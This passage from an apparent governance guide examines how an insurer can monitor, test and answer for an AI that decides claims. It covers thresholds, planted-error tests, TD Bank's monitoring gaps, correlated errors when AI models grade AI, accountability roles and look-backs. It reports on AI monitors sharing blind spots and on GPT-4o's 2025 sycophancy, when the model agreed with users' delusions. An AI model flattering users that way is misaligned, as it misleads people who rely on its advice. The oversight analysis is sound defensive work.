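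That log should include the claims the monitor cleared, with the monitor's score, threshold and version. When a customer later proves that a refusal was wrong, the insurer needs to know whether the monitor missed the error, a reviewer dismissed the flag, or the claim never reached the monitor, because each failure has a different remedy.

### What ten reviewers can find with a monitor

Suppose the monitor flags 90% of serious errors and 1% of sound decisions. It would then flag 18 of the week's 20 wrongful refusals and about 2,000 of the 199,980 sound decisions. The reviewers would receive about 2,018 claims a week, which would take 202 of their 300 hours.

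Only one flagged claim in 112 is a serious error, so reviewers still spend nearly all their time confirming that the AI was right. But with the monitor, the same ten people see 18 serious errors a week, compared with 0.3 under random checks. If they miss 30% of those, the optimistic end of the range from their planted-error test, they find 12.6. That saves customers £25,200 a week, so under the Hand formula the insurer would still be negligent not to use a £10,000 monitor.

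About 7.4 wrongful refusals a week still get through. The monitor misses two of them, and the reviewers see the other 5.4 but approve them. Helping the reviewers would therefore prevent more of these errors than buying a better monitor.

False flags account for most of the workload. Under the assumed settings, a false-flag rate of 2% produces a queue of more than 4,000 claims, but the team can properly read only 3,000. The team could cope with a rate of up to about 1.5%. Loosening the threshold can therefore leave the team with more claims than it can properly read.

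| Threshold | Serious errors flagged | Sound decisions flagged | Claims in the queue | Serious errors reviewers have time to read | Serious errors found, if they miss 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75% | 0.3% | 615 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 2,018 | 18 | 12.6 |
| Loose | 95% | 2% | 4,019 | 14.2 | 9.9 |

The loose setting flags the most errors but leads to the fewest corrections, because the reviewers get through only three-quarters of the queue. They could avoid much of that loss by reviewing the highest-scoring claims first. If they instead hurry to finish the queue, they have about four and a half minutes for each claim and will probably miss more errors.

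The insurer's control plan causes a similar problem, because its rules about documents, policy terms and refusals already hold about 2,000 claims a week for review. Unless the monitor flags many of the same claims, the ten reviewers can't handle both queues, and the insurer would have to hire more or drop the rules that find the fewest problems.

If the monitor runs before letters and payments go out, as it should, false flags also make about 2,000 people a week wait longer for a decision that was already correct.

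### Testing the monitor

The insurer can measure false flags within a week because reviewers see them, but missed errors are much harder to measure. With 2,018 claims in the queue, the team has time to review another 982, which it could pick at random from the 197,982 claims the monitor cleared. Only two of the cleared claims contain a serious error, so the reviewers would come across one about every two years, even if they recognised every error they read.

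The insurer therefore has to test the monitor with planted errors, as it did the reviewers. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 planted wrongful refusals, its true detection rate probably lies between about 83% and 94%. It would then miss roughly one to four real errors a week. The people who set the threshold must not see the planted cases beforehand, or they may tune the monitor to pass the test. The insurer also has to repeat the test whenever the claims AI or the monitor changes.

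The 982 spare reviews can still help find missed errors. Suppose one of the two missed errors is among 5,000 claims that scored just below the threshold. If the reviewers choose only from those claims, they have about a 20% chance each week of including the error, compared with about 0.5% if they choose from all the cleared claims. Banks call this below-the-line testing, and it can show that a threshold is in the wrong place. It can't find errors in claims that scored far below the threshold, so a few of the spare reviews should still be of claims chosen at random from all those cleared.

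None of these tests helps with claims that the monitor never reads. Suppose the monitor can't open scanned documents and clears those claims by default. If half of the serious errors are in those claims, it would flag nine errors a week instead of 18, but a test that used only typed documents would still show 90%. The insurer should compare the number of claims decided each day with the number the monitor read, and enter planted cases at the same point as real ones.

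### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, is an example of what can happen when nobody makes that comparison. On 10 October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to running an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme. Its software had failed to monitor 92% of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value, and ranged from lower to higher risk.

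The bank chose to leave this gap, and the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the law on money laundering, describes how it grew. In 2008 the bank installed its vendor's standard scenarios without considering whether they suited its products. From about 2011 it excluded from monitoring domestic electronic payments, such as wages and bills, along with most cheques and transfers between accounts at the bank. TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the order's other findings.

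The bank left the gap open because of cost. Senior executives expected every department's budget to stay flat from year to year. The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. It also froze changes to its monitoring scenarios during a long software upgrade, and largely froze them again while it replaced the software. Employees proposed six new scenarios between 2017 and 2021, but the bank introduced none of them in that time.

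Many people knew about parts of the problem. In 2012, staff asked for domestic electronic payments to be monitored, and an executive refused. Another employee reported the gap in 2019 and again in 2020. The manager who later became the bank's anti-laundering officer learned in 2017 that investigators didn't typically monitor cheques. The boards knew of some of the auditors' and regulators' complaints about the monitoring, but FinCEN found no evidence that anyone told them about these gaps until late in the period. According to internal coverage reports, the software read electronic payments, but it read only the international ones, and nobody had tested the claim.

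A 2023 trial of the replacement software showed how much the old system missed. Executives saw at least four presentations comparing the two. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-laundering staff, but it began to deal with the gap only after a regulator learned of it.

Some of the transactions the software did screen were hardly better protected. In 2020 the bank added Zelle mobile payments to two monitoring scenarios meant for large wire transfers. Those scenarios looked for transfers of about $10,000 within five days, but a customer could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. According to the Justice Department, the scenarios captured activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle". The bank's executives nevertheless told a regulator that they monitored Zelle payments.

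By 2018, TD had also largely stopped testing its thresholds. That year, after another bank had got into trouble for abandoning below-the-line testing, TD's future anti-money-laundering officer incorrectly told a committee that TD did this testing for every scenario. Until 2022, TD tested the thresholds of only one of about 40 scenarios. It kept adjusting some scenarios, mostly to reduce the number of alerts.

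Even so, there were too many alerts for the staff to handle, and more than 70,000 were waiting in 2018. When a senior executive expressed concern the next year, the head of the global programme suggested, among other things, looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. FinCEN says the bank wilfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions, worth about $1.5 billion. The criminal fine and forfeiture came to $1.89 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), and FinCEN imposed a record $1.3 billion penalty. The Justice Department put the total at about $3 billion, including other regulators' penalties, some of which counted towards these sums. The ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that the bank also accepted five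 years' probation and two outside monitorships, of three and four years. It agreed to limit its growth by keeping the assets of its American banks below $434 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024).

The law that TD broke specifically requires banks to look for suspicious transactions, while the general rules for insurers don't require software to read every claim. But an insurer that buys a monitor should expect similar questions after a failure. Someone has to decide which claims the monitor reads, where to set the threshold for flagging them and how many people review the flags. A careless decision about any of these can leave customers no better protected than they were without the monitor.

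### When AI checks AI

TD's monitor used rules that people wrote. A monitor that is an AI model may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a contributor's post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, argues that this lets companies claim oversight that nobody performs. The monitor produces a clean report, the company presents it as proof of care, and the regulator accepts it, though nobody has checked whether it is true. The post compares this to credit ratings before 2008, when the companies being rated paid for the ratings. AI laboratories say they use automated monitors to watch their own agents, and that people follow up what the monitors flag.

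Recent experiments support the worry about blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Models used as graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too.

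Using several graders helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers to a question. If n graders have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel provides about as much independent evidence as this many graders:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten smaller models whose errors had a correlation of about 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent models. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56, so they are worth about 1.4. Each was 91–93% accurate, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. A majority vote among the three was right 93% of the time, barely better than one model alone, but would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. On a second set of questions, about safety, their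 average accuracy was only 71%.

This also matters when a supplier presents test results. If ten graders each mark the same 100 cases, they produce 1,000 verdicts, but the insurer has learned about only 100 cases. Hossain and colleagues found that treating every verdict as separate evidence could change the conclusion about which of two systems was better in up to 28% of their comparisons.

A common way to avoid shared errors is to choose a monitor that works differently from the AI it checks. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a version of this by comparing decision models with language models. On yes-or-no questions about chemistry answers and health advice, the three main language models agreed with the human markers 70–80% of the time, and the decision models did about as well. But when Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer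 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The figures for a second decision model were 87% and 48%. More expensive language models repeated the same errors. Some of the agreement may reflect mistakes in the human marks, but the two kinds of model clearly differed less than they appeared to.

A second monitor would help the insurer much less if it tended to miss the same errors as the first. If it caught 90% of serious errors, independently of the first, it would flag an average of 1.8 of the two that the first one misses each week. If it also missed 96% of those errors, it would flag one about every 12 weeks. It could also raise as many as 2,000 more false flags a week, which the reviewers have no time to read.

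The published accuracy figures raise a second problem. A grader that wrongly flagged 8% of sound decisions would send the insurer's reviewers 16,000 false flags a week, so the 1% rate in the worked case is demanding. It may be achievable, since most claims are probably easier to judge than test questions chosen to be difficult, and the insurer can set a stricter threshold for flagging. But none of these studies tested insurance claims, so the insurer would have to test this itself.

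A monitor is still useful despite these problems. If shared blind spots cut its detection rate from 90% to 50%, the reviewers would still see ten serious errors a week and catch seven of them, over 30 times as many as with random checks. The Futurium post's conclusion that better models are the only durable answer goes too far, but its complaint about clean reports is much stronger. TD's assurances about Zelle show that a company can give a clean report without using AI.

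The best way to guard against shared errors is to include checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. Ordinary software can look up whether a policy was in force on the day of the loss, or add up an invoice again, and it won't misread a clause as a language model might. People have to decide the doubtful claims, using the original documents. Someone independent of the monitor's supplier should hold the planted cases. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each grader against correct answers for the specific model it grades, because a monitor that works well on one claims AI may miss another's errors.

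The insurer should report the results of those tests instead of saying only that it has a monitor. "We monitor 100% of claims" would be true even if the monitor caught nothing. A regulator could learn much more from hearing that the monitor flagged 90 of 100 planted errors and that staff corrected 63 of them.

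## Deciding who answers: boards, named managers and suppliers

The insurer can now report how many planted errors its monitor flags and its staff correct. Somebody still has to read that report, have the power to act on it, and answer for what happens next. If the insurer doesn't decide who that is before something goes wrong, the blame will probably fall on whoever handled the claim last.

### Boards

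The best-known duty of oversight for directors comes from Delaware law, which governs most large American companies. It began with *Caremark* (1996), in which shareholders sued the directors of a health care company that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over alleged payments to doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement, reasoning that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning when the company may be breaking the law. Delaware's Supreme Court later adopted a test under which directors are liable if they never tried to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it.

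Claimants rarely win, because they have to show bad faith, which is much more than carelessness. Allen himself thought this might be the hardest kind of case to win in company law. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company, and the duty doesn't directly help a customer whose claim the AI refused.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let such a claim go ahead. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to its products. According to the complaint, managers had seen positive tests for listeria, but the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors answered that the company followed food safety regulations and that managers kept them informed about operations in general. The court held that neither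 amounted to a system for the board itself to monitor the company's most important risk. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim over the Boeing 737 MAX, and insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

Wrongful refusals are a central risk for an insurer, roughly as listeria is for an ice cream maker. Even so, directors who received only a yearly count of reviews would probably pass the Delaware test, because even a poor reporting system counts as one. British directors face a stricter test on paper. The Companies Act 2006 requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and a claimant doesn't have to prove bad faith. But, as in Delaware, they owe this duty to the company, and companies seldom sue their own directors.

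A good report can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, argues that an AI system can keep its approval, its documents and its place on the risk register while its use changes. People may defer to a tool that the board approved as an aid until their sign-off becomes a formality. Staff may start using a document-summarising program to rank documents. Erpenbach recommends a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still influences the same decision and carries the same risk as when the board approved it. The argument is short and includes no data, but it fits the case of TD Bank, which screened Zelle payments with rules meant for large wire transfers.

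For this check, the insurer can record a few numbers on the day of approval, such as the mix of claims and the time people spend on each. Suppose claims with foreign hospital invoices make up 1% of the total at approval and 8% two years later. The AI is then doing a job that the board never considered, even if the supplier has changed nothing and every form is in order.

The directors also need to be able to stop the AI. They meet only a few times a year, so in practice they have to decide beforehand which results will oblige managers to stop it, such as staff and the monitor together correcting fewer than half of the planted errors. The minutes should record what the directors asked and decided, as evidence of their oversight. The claimants in *Marchand* relied heavily on how little Blue Bell's minutes contained about food safety.

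### Named managers

British financial regulation goes further than company law by requiring firms to name the individuals in charge. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities that sets out what they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. The regulator has to prove the failure, and it has committed to judging managers by what was reasonable at the time.

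Suppose the insurer's claims director holds one of these roles. Some of the 20 wrongful refusals a week may break the FCA's rule against rejecting claims unreasonably, so she could have to show what she did about them. She would struggle if all she had done was read that 99.99% of decisions were sound and see ten reviewers at work. The planted-error results, a record of the decision to buy a monitor and a note of why she didn't hire 657 more reviewers would give her a much better answer, even though about seven valid claims a week would still go unpaid.

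Regulators have seldom used these powers, but one case resembles the insurer's. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. He was responsible for establishing that the supplier's platform would work, and the PRA found that he had not made sure that TSB properly reassessed the supplier's ability to do the job or obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

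#### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, how AI might change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) sorts uses of AI into five levels by the role left to people, and judges how well the regime would work at each. The last column applies these levels to the insurer.

| Role left to people | How the regime copes, according to Mills | What it would look like at the insurer |
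|---|---|---|
| Operator: a person uses AI as a tool | Works | A handler asks the AI to find a policy clause |
| Collaborator: they work together | Works | The two draft a letter |
| Consultant: AI recommends, a person decides | Works, but may need people to challenge the AI effectively | A handler reads the AI's advice and decides |
| Approver: AI prepares, a person authorises | Oversight becomes harder | Ten people sign off 200,000 decisions |
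| Observer: AI acts within limits, a person monitors | Control is difficult to prove | The worked case |

At the observer level, it is still clear who is accountable, but that person finds it harder to exercise control. Mills warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible in practice, especially when a model is opaque and its behaviour drifts. He drew on 140 written submissions and many meetings. No firm argued for a different model of accountability, though many wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. This is unsurprising because firms seldom ask for more personal liability, but Mills also gives an independent reason to keep the regime. In a race to adopt AI, a company might treat fines as a cost of growth, but managers who are personally accountable would find that harder to do.

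The levels don't account for how much time people have. A handler is in the consultant's position whether they decide each claim after six minutes with the documents or accept the AI's recommendation after ten seconds. In the second case, the handler has little more control than an observer, although on paper the regime should work equally well in both. *The Mills Review* partly addresses this in its remark about effective challenge, but an insurer that sorted its systems by level alone could still class its riskiest system as safe.

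Mills recommended that the FCA track how far firms have moved along this scale, clarify what reasonable steps mean when AI acts with more freedom, and expect firms to keep testing systems after deployment. Kirk, Toms and colleagues note in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that he did not propose any new senior management roles. They advise that a firm is unlikely to satisfy the regime merely by asserting that a person is in the loop. It should write down what that person has to do, when they can intervene, and where a problem goes next.

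#### What the FCA has done since

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the publication contains 20 case studies and that the FCA is taking six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work, including the one on accountability.

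Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says senior managers must understand an AI system well enough to challenge it, though the FCA doesn't expect them to master every technical detail. The FCA considers it good practice for them to take responsibility for the system's risks from the design stage. It also warns firms not to rely too heavily on a person stepping in. If reviewers keep correcting the same fault, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses it. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* adds that some firms had deployed AI before setting up any governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them, and adding controls later left gaps in accountability.

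The examples create no new requirements and prescribe no single model, so the claims director still can't look up how much evidence would be enough. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for more. According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), it recommended comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on accountability and the level of assurance expected from senior managers. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that the FCA's findings reveal little about what it expects. Legislation may not help soon either, since CMS, in *The Mills Review*, does not expect the coming reforms of the regime to settle what reasonable steps mean for AI.

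The FCA has some reason to wait. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The regulator has therefore probably seen few firms like the insurer in the worked case. But a manager who lets AI decide 200,000 claims a week needs to know the standard before the FCA has collected its examples.

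### The NHS safety case

English hospitals have had a more detailed method for years. The NHS standard DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy health software, and its companion, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. The 2018 version of DCB0160, which NHS England has since been reviewing, requires the deploying organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management.

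The organisation keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, why, how badly it could hurt a patient and what controls reduce the risk. If a hospital uses AI to write discharge summaries, one hazard might be that a summary includes a drug the patient has stopped taking. The cause might be an old medication list, the harm a dangerous dose, and the control a pharmacist's check. The safety case then sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for this use in this hospital. Senior management authorises the deployment, and the hospital has to repeat the process for updates and other modifications.

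Under the Senior Managers Regime, the claims director faces a personal penalty but can choose her own method. DCB0160 prescribes the method a clinical safety officer must follow, but does not itself provide for fines. The insurer would do well to combine the two by requiring the claims director to sign a safety case. She would have to write down, for example, that the third limit in the control plan cannot stop an AI that cites a real clause but misreads it. The next manager could then see that she had known about this weakness and chosen to accept it.

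Hazard logs can make frequent errors look rare when the volume of decisions is high. Teams usually score a hazard's likelihood on a scale of about five steps, and an error that affects one decision in 10,000 sounds very unlikely. At the insurer, it happens 20 times a week. The log should therefore give the expected number of people harmed each week alongside the score.

### The nearest person

Without records like these, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper. She argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after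 ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice at taking over in such a situation.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows why such cases can be hard to judge. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. They also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but so was Uber, because it relied on one person in a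 monotonous job to catch what its software missed.

Even with the monitor running, the insurer's reviewers miss 5.4 serious errors a week, so each of the ten passes about 28 wrongful refusals a year while performing as well as the others. Disciplining reviewers for every miss would soon leave their manager without a team. It would be fairer to hold them responsible for what they control, such as opening the original documents and reporting when they have too little time. The manager answers for the queue, the targets and the number of staff. The log should therefore record what the reviewer saw and how long she had, as well as her name.

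Britain has written this kind of protection into law for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a vehicle drives before the government will authorise the vehicle as self-driving. While the system is in control, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. That person still has other duties, such as insuring the car, and must take over when the car gives a proper warning. A separate Act of 2018 covers compensation. The vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

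The immunity works because the authorised company must show that the car drives safely without a person watching it, and must ensure that it continues to do so. Nobody authorises claims software in this way, and no statute protects a claims handler. But the insurer can adopt a similar rule of its own, under which a reviewer answers for an error only if she had the evidence, time and power to correct it.

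### Suppliers

The person nearest the error usually has little control over the model, and her employer may not have much more. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that accountability stays inside an organisation while control moves to its suppliers. It adds that new rules can make this worse, because companies respond with committees that have no power to stop a system and that scatter authority among departments. Frimpong offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. The first claim describes the insurer, which answers to customers for a model that another company can change.

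American courts have begun to consider whether the supplier should answer too. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and never got one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed the job of rejecting candidates to its software. She saw no reason to treat rejections by software differently from rejections by a person.

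In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its customers' systems had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 she added applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had since bought. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. The rulings also gave employers no protection, because if the argument succeeds, an applicant can sue both the supplier and the company that used its software.

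#### What a contract can shift

The deployer and supplier divide the cost by contract, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to repay the other side's losses. Suppliers often cap it at a year's fees. Suppose the insurer pays its claims AI supplier £520,000 a year, the indemnity is capped at that amount, and the bad update from the earlier example wrongly refuses 2,000 customers. The insurer can't recover the £4 million of claims, because it owed that money anyway. If tracing and compensating each customer costs a further £300, its own loss is £600,000, of which the indemnity covers £520,000. A hospital with the same cap would be far worse off, because caring for a single brain-damaged patient can cost millions.

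Information from a supplier is often more useful than money. According to Mondaq, the FCA suggests that firms consider negotiating notice of model updates and planning how they would leave a supplier they depend on. The insurer should also have audit rights that let it run its own planted cases through the model and get the logs for any decision a customer disputes, because a supplier's summary of its own tests won't help the claims director much, just as it wouldn't have helped Abarca.

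Contracts cannot transfer or exclude some responsibilities. A customer who has no contract with the supplier isn't bound by its disclaimers, and English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A hospital with a non-delegable duty keeps that duty whatever its contracts say. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises the FCA's position as being that a financial firm cannot outsource responsibility to a technology supplier or a language model. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) points out that firms and individuals remain accountable even for model behaviour outside their direct control. This rule is harsh, but it seems fair as long as the deployer could have refused to buy the system or stopped using it.

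#### Insurance against AI errors

Deployers can also insure against part of the cost, but cover for AI is becoming less certain. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering professionals and company directors. A board that adopts AI should therefore check its own cover as well as the company's.

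Other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, back a policy that the start-up Armilla began to offer in 2025. It pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed level. To claim, the organisation needs to know how well its system performed before and after it got worse. The claims insurer could easily show that wrongful refusals had risen from 20 a week to 2,000, but could hardly prove a rise to 40 by random sampling. The FCA's rules forbid insuring a British financial firm against an FCA fine.

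### The insurer's accountability record

The insurer can put all this on one page. Each row needs a single owner, who can order a stop without asking anyone else, and a deputy with the same power. A real record would give people's names as well as their jobs.

| Decision | Owner | Power to stop | Evidence kept | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which types of claim the AI may decide | Board, through the chair of its risk committee | Withdraw approval for any type | Minutes, claim mix at approval and now | Another member of the committee |
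| Whether the AI keeps running today | Claims director | Switch to the previous version or to manual work | Weekly error estimate with its range, planted-error results, safety case | Head of claims operations |
| Whether to install a model update | Head of claims technology | Keep the old version in use | Supplier's notice, test results, cases where the versions disagreed | Senior engineer |
| Where to set the monitor's threshold | Head of claims quality | Reverse any change | Flags, queue length, reasons for each change | Senior quality analyst |
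| Whether the checks work | Chief risk officer | Block a threshold change or an update | Planted cases, held away from the claims team | Head of model testing |
| Whether to refuse a claim above £50,000 | Senior claims handler | Pay the claim or hold the letter | Original documents, the handler's own reasons | Second senior handler |
| Whether to keep using the supplier | Chief operating officer | Suspend the supplier's system without its consent | Contract, audit results, exit plan | Head of procurement |

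Two of the rows deliberately overlap so that nobody both sets a threshold and assesses the test results. The head of claims quality can adjust the monitor, but the chief risk officer holds the planted cases and can block the change. Reviewers don't own any of these decisions, but they can pay an ordinary claim that the AI wrongly refused, and they can report a pattern directly to the chief risk officer if their manager ignores it.

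Someone should test the record by ringing a deputy on a Saturday, without warning, and asking her to switch the AI back to its previous version. The record is wrong if she has to call the claims director for the password.

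## When a failure is found late: stopping it, tracing those affected and redress

A deputy who can roll back the AI on a Saturday can prevent new errors, but that doesn't help customers whose claims the AI has already refused. Finding them requires a look-back, a re-examination of past outputs to identify everyone affected by a fault discovered late.

Suppose the insurer relied on random checks alone for 26 weeks and then found that its usual 20 wrongful refusals a week all came from one fault. By then the AI would have made 5.2 million decisions and wrongly refused 520 people, and the insurer would owe them £1.04 million. Responding to the failure takes seven steps, and poor preparation can make any of them impossible.

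| Step | What can make it impossible |
|---|---|
| Stop or restrict the system | Nobody kept a working earlier version |
| Preserve the records | Routine deletion has already erased the logs |
| Establish when the fault began | Nobody recorded which model version made each decision |
| Find those affected | The logs contain the decisions but not the documents behind them |
| Notify them and the authorities | Customers have moved, or nobody knows which authority to tell |
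| Repair the harm | Money can't undo it |
| Test the fix | Nobody kept the cases that went wrong |

### Stopping the fault and keeping the evidence

At 20 errors a week, the AI wrongly refuses about three people a day, so the insurer can take a few hours to choose the narrowest restriction that works. If all the errors are in the 500 claims a week that include foreign hospital invoices, the reviewers can decide those claims themselves in 50 hours and leave the rest to the AI. If nobody knows the cause yet, the insurer can let the AI keep paying claims but hold back its refusal letters.

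Before anyone changes the system, someone should copy the model version, its instructions and settings, and the logs. A hasty repair can overwrite the evidence. It can also add to the harm, as when Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses by removing the wrong code. Someone also has to switch off routine deletion, because if the insurer keeps logs for only six months, each week of delay erases the records of another 200,000 decisions, including about 20 of the wrongful refusals. Six months is too short in any case, since customers in England generally have six years to sue on a contract.

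OpenAI had to move faster in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it excessively agreeable. Users widely reported that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

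OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's standard test results generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of good advice. It chose to launch because users had responded well. A larger trial would probably not have helped, since it would have collected more of the same ratings. OpenAI believes user ratings were also part of the cause, because it had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which can favour agreeable answers.

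| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI's response was quick by most standards because it still had the old version and could change the instructions while it prepared the switch. But restoring a model affects only its future replies. OpenAI mentions no attempt in its account to trace people who had acted on the bad advice, and it is hard to see how it could have found them all.

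### Establishing when the fault began

The insurer may be able to find the start date from its logs without rereading any claims. If the AI normally refuses 50 of the 500 foreign-invoice claims each week, the fault raises that to about 70. Random variation would seldom change the number by more than about 13, so a weekly chart of these refusals should show roughly when the rise began. This works only if the logs record the type of invoice.

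To confirm the date, staff can run some of the wrongly refused claims through each model version in use over the period. If the March version pays them and the April version refuses them, the April update is the likely cause. Du and Chen say an exact result requires the same model weights, the same tool versions and a fixed random seed. The number of requests the server handles at once can also change the result. When an outside company hosts the model, the insurer can usually only run each claim through each version many times and compare how often each refuses it. The insurer can't make this comparison if the supplier has deleted the April version.

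If the insurer starts the look-back too late, it leaves out about 20 people for each week it misses. When the evidence is unclear, it should start from the earliest plausible date.

### Finding the 520

Ten reviewers would need about 33 years to reread all 5.2 million decisions. The insurer can instead run its monitor over them, at the accuracy assumed earlier, or search for claims that match the known cause.

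| Method | Claims to read | Time for ten reviewers | Serious errors that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread everything | 5.2 million | 33 years | 520 |
| Run the monitor over everything | About 52,500 | 17.5 weeks | 468 |
| Search for foreign hospital invoices | 13,000 | 4.3 weeks | 520 |

Searching by cause is clearly the best method if the insurer is sure of the cause and the logs identify the right claims. Otherwise the insurer needs the monitor, and may be able to shorten its queue by leaving out paid claims. If the AI refuses one claim in ten and false flags are spread evenly, the queue falls to about 5,700 claims, or less than two weeks' work. If the monitor mostly flags refusals, leaving out paid claims shortens the queue very little.

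The reviewers already spend 202 of their 300 hours a week checking current claims that the monitor flags, so the extra 17.5 weeks of full-time work would take them about a year. Ten temporary reviewers could do it in 17.5 weeks for £175,000, which is less than a fifth of the £936,000 that the insurer owes the 468 customers.

If reviewers miss 30% of the errors they read, as before, they will correct about 328 of the 468 that reach them. A second person reading the claims that the first reviewer rejected could find up to 98 more, though fewer if both tend to miss the same errors.

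The monitor never flags the other 52, so the insurer can reach them only by writing to everyone whose claim it refused and offering a review. In a trial the FCA published in 2013, a firm wrote to nearly 200,000 customers who might have been owed money. About 1.5% replied to the original letter, and clearer wording and a reminder raised that to about 12%. If the insurer wrote to 520,000 refused customers and 12% replied, it would have 62,400 claims to review, another 21 weeks of work for ten people. At that rate, only about six of the 52 would reply. The true number should be higher, since people who know their claim was good have more reason to reply, but some of the 520 will probably never get their money.

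### Telling those affected

Only one in 1,000 of the insurer's 520,000 customers was wrongly refused, so it has a reason not to write to all of them on the first day. It can tell the regulator at once, then write to customers whose claims match the fault, and invite everyone else to get in touch when it has people ready to answer. Waiting is much harder to justify when an organisation already knows whom it has affected.

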